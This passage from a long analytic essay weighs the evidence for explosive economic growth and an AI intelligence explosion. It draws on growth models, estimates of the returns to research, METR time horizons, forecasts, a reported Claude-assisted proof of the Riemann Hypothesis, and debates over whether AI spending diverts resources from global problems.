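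Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, used GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, to test how strong these effects would have to be. With the default settings, annual growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. They then changed the model so that investors were more cautious, AI companies captured less of the value they create, and displaced workers could not change jobs. Growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

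A simpler calculation helps explain why partial automation has such a large effect. GATE assumes that tasks can replace one another only to a limited degree, which is set by a single parameter. In an economy made up only of labour, with GATE's value for that parameter, output can rise by at most 73 percent if AI does 30 percent of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people stay in their old jobs. The tasks people still do limit the rise. If it takes three years, the economy grows by 20 percent a year, but if it takes thirty, it grows by less than 2 percent a year, so whether anyone would call the growth explosive depends on how quickly AI is adopted. Growth then stops until AI takes over more tasks.

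GATE leaves out most of what makes adoption slow, including the time firms need to reorganise and the robots needed for physical work. Its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 will probably be wrong, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. The model also calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why investors disagree so strongly with the model. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, an estimate that would look too low after one decade of very strong growth.

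### Which growth rates would count as evidence

World output grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, and NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* forecasts about the same rate through 2027. Roodman's method of comparing prices between countries gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing economies, which puts growth a little above 3 percent. The table compares this growth with the smooth curve that corresponds to Roodman's estimates, and with a curve of the same shape that reaches infinity in 2063, the end of his 95 percent range.

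| Year | Growth on a curve ending in 2047 | Growth on a curve ending in 2063 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |
| 2030 | 11% | 6% |
| 2035 | 15% | 7% |
| 2040 | 26% | 8% |

The world is already well below both curves. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives even odds of growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043. Rising from 3 percent to 30 percent by then would now require a sharp break from the trend, so the trend no longer supports that forecast.

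One year of fast growth would be weak evidence, since output also jumps when an economy recovers from a slump, as it did in 2021. Five straight years of world growth above 6 percent by 2035 would be much better evidence, since the world economy grew by about 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, the fastest period on record. Growth above 10 percent by 2040 would strongly support the forecast, particularly if productivity and capital's share of income were also rising, as Nordhaus's model requires.

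If growth stays below 4 percent until 2035, the historical curve will have failed as a guide to this century. That would not settle what AI could do, because growth might have stayed slow only because machines still couldn't do most jobs. The explosive-growth models would fail more clearly if AI did 40 percent of paid tasks while output still grew by only 3 or 4 percent a year. Hanson's version is harder to refute, because his industrial phase can continue at its usual pace until the next jump. He suggested that this jump might come within a century of his 2000 paper, so slow growth in the 2030s would hardly count against him.

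## Can an intelligence explosion be tested, and what do the measurements show?

An intelligence explosion should be visible in AI research well before it changes world output, because the feedback loop runs within AI research. Good didn't say what the loop is supposed to do or which measurements would differ if it were failing, and we need to know both to look for an explosion.

### Chalmers's argument

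The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
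3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

For premise 1, Chalmers argues that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 depends on how people build the AI. People already create human-level minds by having children, but they can't make their children more intelligent by improving at reproduction. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method, so he expects AI built in those ways to lead to AI+.

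Premise 3 is the step missing from Good's argument. It needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows without limit. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original designer.

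Chalmers also points out that the argument depends on the scale, because rescaling a measure of intelligence can always turn steady gains into shrinking ones. He therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't refer to intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises along with it. Whether the two rise together is a factual question, and he thinks scientific ability is more likely to rise this way than happiness.

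After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a commentary hosted by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but the definitions rely on the distance between a person and a mouse, which nobody can measure. The time limits make the claim even harder to test, since a forecast that allows centuries can't be proven wrong in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Chalmers was cautious about dates and said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040. His paper is useful here mainly because it identifies the proportionality thesis as the key premise, which economists have a way to quantify.

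### A model with numbers

Let A stand for how good AI is, and R for the amount of effort that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation often assume that A grows like this:

dA/dt = k × R^a × A^(1−b)

Here k is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as AI improves.

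While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does the research, so that R is proportional to A, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(*a*−*b*). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(*b*−*a*) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if *a* is larger than *b* and longer if it is smaller. In all three cases in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

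| | a − b = 0.5 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times as long | Equally long | 1.41 times as long |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 16 days | 12 months | 23 years |
| Time to grow about a thousandfold | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| Time for all later doublings | 1 month | No limit | No limit |

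In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. The model must break down before then, but that could happen after machines have become far more capable than people. In the right-hand column, AI also does all its own research and never stops improving, but its progress keeps slowing, so automating the research is not enough by itself to cause an explosion.

The columns are also identical for the first twelve months. Three doublings would take 26 months in one case and 53 in the other, so a fair test needs a few years of data after AI takes over the research.

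Past research gives some idea of how *a* compares with *b*. If A has grown at a steady rate while people did the research, that rate must be *a*/*b* times the growth rate of research effort. So *a* is larger than *b* if A has more than doubled each time research effort doubled. Economists call *a*/*b* the return to research.

Researchers at Epoch put the ratio at about 1.4 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, report that earlier estimates give a substantial probability of a ratio above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They think the data are weak and the models misspecified, and would prefer experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort, and argues that the feedback could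 outpace the diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model can overstate the case for an explosion when progress in one kind of software comes from advances elsewhere, and that frequent, regular data on software research are rare.

A ratio a little above 1 may not be enough either, because research also needs physical inputs such as equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation for technology in general, but separates these inputs from mental work. Labour accounts for about 70 percent of American research spending, which suggests that doubling mental work alone raises effective effort by about 62 percent. If the same split held in AI research, the return to research would have to exceed 1.43 for AI thinking alone to set off an explosion. The estimate for computer vision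 is just below that.

### Can a shortage of computing power break the loop?

The main physical input to AI research is computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail. Sceptics say a million artificial researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Optimists answer that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

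Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out who is right. They supposed that AI could replace human researchers completely while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between thinking and computing power. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible, provided the return to research is also high enough. If it is below 1, the stock of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, in which case human researchers could have caused one by themselves.

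Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper compared with wages. The companies bought so much more computing power that the estimate was 2.58, which favours the optimists. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Models had grown so quickly that an experiment close to the size of the best current model had become more expensive, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values make no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

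So the same data support both sides, depending on what researchers run short of. The data are also limited to 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used to train their models. Epoch has since estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

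Newer models don't settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways progress can help: AI systems that do research become cheaper to run, or they take over tasks that only people could do. By its own account, it leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay before an improvement speeds up research. This delay could greatly slow the growth shown in the left-hand column of the table, where the fifth doubling takes three months and the tenth takes sixteen days. If training and testing a new model takes three months, the doublings can't keep to that schedule, even though the feedback is strong enough to sustain it.

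If better AI earns a company more money, the company can also buy more chips, which eases the shortage of computing power. This is slower than improving software because it depends on building factories and power stations.

### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the first serious attempt to determine whether today's loop is above or below the threshold. It keeps the growth equation above, but instead of assuming that doubling A doubles research effort, it tries to measure how much research effort increases. Cunningham works at METR, which evaluates AI systems and supported the study.

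They measure A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Matching the language model GPT-2, for example, took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months.

The calculation has three parts:

- **Return to research.** Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so one doubling of effort buys one doubling of efficiency.
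- **Efficiency to capability.** Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
- **Capability to research.** To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive. That works out at roughly 15 percent for each point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude, its AI model, made them four times as productive. The company's newest model in the study scored 16 points above the one released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by about half. Productivity would have to double for AI alone to sustain progress, without more staff or chips, so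 on these numbers progress would slow.

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker. But the threshold is also uncertain. They took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study, and a more recent estimate from Epoch puts the improvement at tenfold a year. If only that number changes, the threshold drops from 15 percent to about 7, and the loop is already strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

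Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. If training a model involves two equally expensive jobs and AI makes one of them almost free, efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until AI gets better at the other job. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of mathematics, and slowly at others.

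### METR's time horizons

METR's own measure is the best-known evidence of acceleration. It times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and works out how long a task can be before a system's success rate falls to 50 percent. That length is the system's time horizon. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. (METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth.)

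The doubling time has also been getting shorter. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. This shortening matches the prediction in the left-hand column of the table. But spending on staff and chips was growing very quickly over the same period, which would speed up progress even without feedback.

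A horizon can also rise faster than the ability behind it, which is another example of Chalmers's point about scales. A system that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps in a row. Raising its accuracy to 99.5 percent, an improvement few users would notice, doubles the horizon to 138 steps. A system that never made a mistake would have an infinite horizon, whether or not it was especially clever.

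In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but said it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons because its current tasks weren't hard enough. The most useful series for testing an intelligence explosion therefore stopped being reliable at the top end just as AI began to do a noticeable share of AI research.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

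Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent by August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no one outside the company has repeated the ratings.

Claude's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If the 26 percent measures time, and Claude did its part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A company that sells AI has an incentive to announce such a doubling, so its report that it found none is fairly credible.

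The other figures fit the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If eight times as much code has not produced twice the progress, writing code was not what limited the research. The limit may have been deciding what to try, where the change is smaller but perhaps more important. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Claude made the better choice 50 percent of the time with models from 2025 and 64 percent with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

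The technologist Ramez Naam, who asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, considered the results on OpenAI's real research tasks flat. Epoch's index partly supports his reading, since the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 without speeding up further. Neither finding rules out a later explosion, because a loop that is just starting looks like ordinary progress, as the table shows. But both are evidence against the claim that an explosion was already visible in the summer of 2026.

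### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | AI better than 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
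| The institute's superforecasters, people with outstanding records | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (May 2026) | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| Experts in a METR pilot study (August 2025) | Growth in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by efficiency, triples | 20 percent by 2029 |
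| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8 percent by 2029 |

Most of the table concerns claim 1, that machines surpass people. Only the METR study included a question about acceleration, and both groups thought acceleration unlikely. A machine that builds its own successor, as Clark forecasts, would not necessarily lead to an explosion, because each successor could take longer to arrive than the last, as in the right-hand column.

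All these forecasts also date from before November 2026, when an event that most forecasters had placed in the 2030s or later took place.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that tightly limits how unevenly the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, divisible only by 1 and themselves) can be scattered among the whole numbers. Mathematicians proved many results by assuming he was right, but nobody could prove the hypothesis itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000.

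On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They had worked on it since 6 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations, and he credits Claude with finding the right length for the series. He also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out.

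He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. He didn't publish a version that a person could read, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the real Riemann Hypothesis, or stop an author from adding a convenient assumption, so people had to check for both. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one of these programs accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, and that the proof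 uses only Lean's three standard axioms. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check separately.

The Clay Institute has not paid the prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

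Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July and around 2035 just before the announcement, though he allows that some had not updated their forecasts lately. When asked for the chance of a proof within forty days, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in October that a solution could not be expected before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

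In all these cases forecasters underestimated how fast progress would be, whereas critics of the singularity worry that forecasters overestimate it. Some people may have overcorrected afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market's odds of someone settling P versus NP, another of the Clay problems, before 2028 jumped from 5 percent to more than 50 within a week, which he calls an overreaction.

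The proof is strong evidence for claim 1 in one field. A machine made the decisive steps on a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. It did so in public, and anyone with enough computing power can check the result. It is less clear how much Claude could have done alone, because Alpöge is an expert in this part of mathematics and chose the direction, and nobody has repeated the experiment without him. The proof also did not give mathematicians the understanding they usually want from one. Tao said afterwards that "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did".

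The proof is weaker evidence for claim 2, the feedback loop. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because Lean can check whether a step works almost instantly and with very little computation. Testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues had written in September that an acceleration in narrow abilities might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while messier fields moved slowly. The proof fits that scenario, but rapid progress without any feedback could also have produced it.

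### "Welcome to the Singularity"

Two days after Alpöge's note, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long post on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, his argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to excel at a mathematics competition for teenagers. The competition's hardest problems demand more raw thinking than most engineering or office work. Over the next two years, researchers supplied the practical knowledge the models lacked, and AI came close to solving coding. Wang argues that the Riemann Hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, including AI research, so the same pattern should repeat, with AI automating AI research and improving itself at superhuman levels.

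This argument has merit, but it assumes that difficulty is a single scale, so a machine that can do the hardest task can also do every easier one. Chess programs were beating world champions long before any program could write a decent letter. Wang also says that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still stand in the way. Sceptics expect the loop to stall at experimentation, and a proof in pure mathematics can't show that they are wrong, because it needs no experiments. Wang gave no deadline for the automation of AI research, but if his precedent is a good guide, the gap should again be about two years, so late 2028 is a fair date to judge his prediction.

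Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, reports that Wang criticised people in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and, after a backlash, added that "this path is not inevitable".

Elon Musk went further the same day, writing "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). He was replying to a joke about the Riemann Hypothesis and an AI company's valuation. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

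Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn in twenty hours. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), one reader replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training. LeCun's example is only a partial answer, because driving may not count as an intellectual task. But he did name something people could observe that would prove him wrong.

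Musk's announcement can't fail in that way. He gave no criterion, so nothing that happens next year could show that the singularity did not arrive on 22 November 2026. A sceptic who declared, also without a criterion, that it had not arrived would be equally impossible to refute. Such declarations don't test the forecast, though Musk's does show that he was impressed, as many mathematicians were.

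In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that for three decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis, more than any other mathematical result, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A sign that people chose beforehand is much stronger evidence than one they pick afterwards, because they could not have fitted it to the event. Yudkowsky concludes that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything that can definitely be tested, including the improvement of AI. That may be right, but it is a further prediction that needs its own evidence.

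Musk could have argued for a singularity in Vinge's sense, a limit on prediction, because forecasts of the date of this proof were off by years. One bad miss proves little, since forecasters also misjudge elections. If Vinge was right, however, good forecasters should start to do badly on questions about science and technology in general, which could be checked against their records.

### What would settle it

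The table sets out the criteria that Musk left out. Some of its thresholds come from the models and forecasts above. The rest are judgement calls, and it would be reasonable to move them by a year or a few percentage points, but only before seeing the results.

| By the end of | Would support an intelligence explosion | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Each extra point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive, over several new models | The gain is still about 9 percent a point, although AI leads most of the research |
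| 2027 | A company's pace of progress doubles for a full year without faster growth in staff or chips | AI leads three-quarters of the research and the pace has not doubled |
| 2028 | AI builds a better successor without human help, as Clark thinks likely, and that successor builds the next one sooner | No AI does so, or each successor takes longer than the last |
| 2028 | AI does nearly all AI research, as Wang's precedent implies | AI excels at mathematics and code, but experiments still hold the research back |
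| 2029 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2025 | It grows no faster than in 2025, although AI does much of the research |
| 2030 | Machines outdo the best people at nearly every intellectual task, which meets Vinge's deadline | They still fail at many such tasks, so Vinge's date was wrong, though a later explosion remains possible |
| 2030 | Forecasters with good records do no better than chance on one-year questions about technology | They do about as well as they did in 2025 |
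| 2032 | Three doublings of efficiency in a row, each shorter than the last, with AI doing the research and the stock of chips fixed | The doublings stay the same length or get longer under those conditions |

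## Should technologists work on pressing global problems instead?

Some of these tests won't be complete until 2032, and engineers have to decide before then what to work on. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the essay that called the singularity a religious vision, John Horgan (2008) admitted that he was 54, with a trick knee, and would love to believe in it. But in his closing paragraphs, which The Dish quoted, he said he wanted engineers and scientists to help solve problems that threaten people now, including poverty, hunger, AIDS, climate change, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, "rather than indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the singularity".

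The advice to work on pressing global problems instead could be right even if the singularity is a scientific forecast. In 1970 Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, asked the NASA scientist Ernst Stuhlinger how he could propose spending billions of dollars on a flight to Mars while children on Earth were starving. Her question was a good one even though rockets are not a religious fantasy. The advice could also be wrong if the singularity is a religious vision, because work inspired by religion can do practical good, as it has in the many hospitals founded by religious orders.

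Horgan therefore needs two other premises, which he didn't spell out:

1. Work on the singularity uses people and money that would otherwise go to the world's problems.
2. It does less good than work on those problems would.

Critics of AI companies have since added a third, that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

### Money

In 2008 the first premise hardly mattered, because the Singularity Institute had only a handful of employees. The sums are enormous now, if all spending on AI counts as work on the singularity. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to 740 billion, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts it close to $750 billion. Most of this pays for data centres and their equipment.

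The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, counted $174.3 billion in official aid to poorer countries in 2025. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) estimates that international health aid was $39.1 billion that year, less than half of what donors gave in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The United States alone cut its health aid by more than $9 billion, according to Think Global Health (2025).

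| | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies' capital spending, 2026 | About $730 billion | One year |
| Official aid, 2025 | $174.3 billion | 87 days |
| International health aid, 2025 | $39.1 billion | 20 days |
| American cut in health aid, 2025 | Over $9 billion | About 5 days |

OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall a further 6.9 percent in 2026, with the deepest cuts in health. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* attributes three-quarters of the 2025 drop to the United States government, which would presumably have made its cuts even if no new AI data centres had been built.

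It is much harder to say how much of the AI spending depends on belief in a singularity, because the companies also have an ordinary reason to build, which is customer demand. Business Standard reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that customers wanted more capacity than Google could supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also describes demand for AI as "hot". A chief executive who dismissed Kurzweil's ideas would still want a share of that business. But some of the largest customers are AI companies that openly aim for AGI or something beyond it, and they might rent far fewer chips if they only wanted to sell a better search engine. Nobody has published a breakdown. If even a tenth of the spending depended on such hopes, that share would be $73 billion, nearly twice the world's health aid.

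That money would not have gone to clinics, though. A company that cancels a data centre keeps the cash or returns it to shareholders. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, an article on a Turkish investor site, reports that Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025, and nothing in the same months of 2026. Those figures suggest that the money for AI came first from what shareholders would have received. Shareholders already seem restless, since the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their third-quarter results. They would probably have been no happier if the companies had given the money to the World Health Organization.

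A government could still tax the four companies' capital spending. A 1.3 percent tax would raise about $9.5 billion, roughly what the United States cut from health aid. But a tax on tobacco or yachts could raise money too, and either tax would require legislators, rather than engineers, to change what they do.

### People and electricity

The first premise is stronger for people, because an engineer can change jobs more easily than a company can change its shareholders. According to Stanford's AI Index, industry and universities each hired about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2011. By 2022, industry was hiring 71 percent and universities 20 percent. Some of these people would otherwise have worked on climate models or the spread of disease, and others on advertising, as many talented programmers did before the AI boom. Nobody knows the proportions.

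Electricity use is a more direct conflict, because burning gas to power data centres adds to climate change. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. AI accounts for only part of this use, but for much of the growth. The agency expected data centres to cause nearly half of the increase in US electricity demand up to 2030.

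The agency also calculated that wide use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could prevent more emissions than data centres cause. These savings are less certain than the emissions because, as the agency noted, nothing currently ensures such wide use.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Timnit Gebru, who co-developed the TESCREAL thesis, is one of the best-known defenders of the third premise. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because people might lose control of them. Gebru and three colleagues, who had written an influential paper together on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. They argued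 that talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the people who build them to the systems themselves.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that June headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* complains that rich countries' fears for humanity's future can attract investment while people in poorer countries bear its costs now. It also cites a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers.

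In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this distraction happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much the outcomes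 would matter.

The stories about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people remained more worried about present harms, which they considered more likely. In the first experiment, those who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

In the second experiment, however, the extinction stories lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A calculation from its p-value suggests that this result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large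 one is unlikely.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding, so she is unlikely to have been trying to flatter the people who issue them. Gilardi drew a milder lesson in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

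The experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, and readers could give every danger a ten. A parliament with one afternoon for AI has to choose which dangers to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are Gebru's main concerns.

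The evidence on institutions is mixed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That looks like the neglect critics had predicted, though the government's stated reason was national security rather than extinction. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI in hiring and credit scoring and also places extra duties on the most powerful models, so legislators addressed both concerns.

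It is also unclear whether warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, as the distraction argument often assumes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry. The warnings also don't seem to hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern than extinction did. Those effects are probably a better starting point for persuading voters to support AI regulation.

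### Could the research solve the other problems too?

John Messerly accepts part of Horgan's advice, conceding that bringing about the singularity may not be a top priority, but he replies that cracking the neural code "may solve most of our other problems." Stuhlinger gave the nun a similar answer. He told her about a German count who supported a lens grinder while the townspeople, suffering from plague, complained about the waste. The lenses led to the microscope, which helped doctors defeat diseases like plague. But Stuhlinger chose this example knowing how it ended, and many other hobbies that counts paid for led nowhere.

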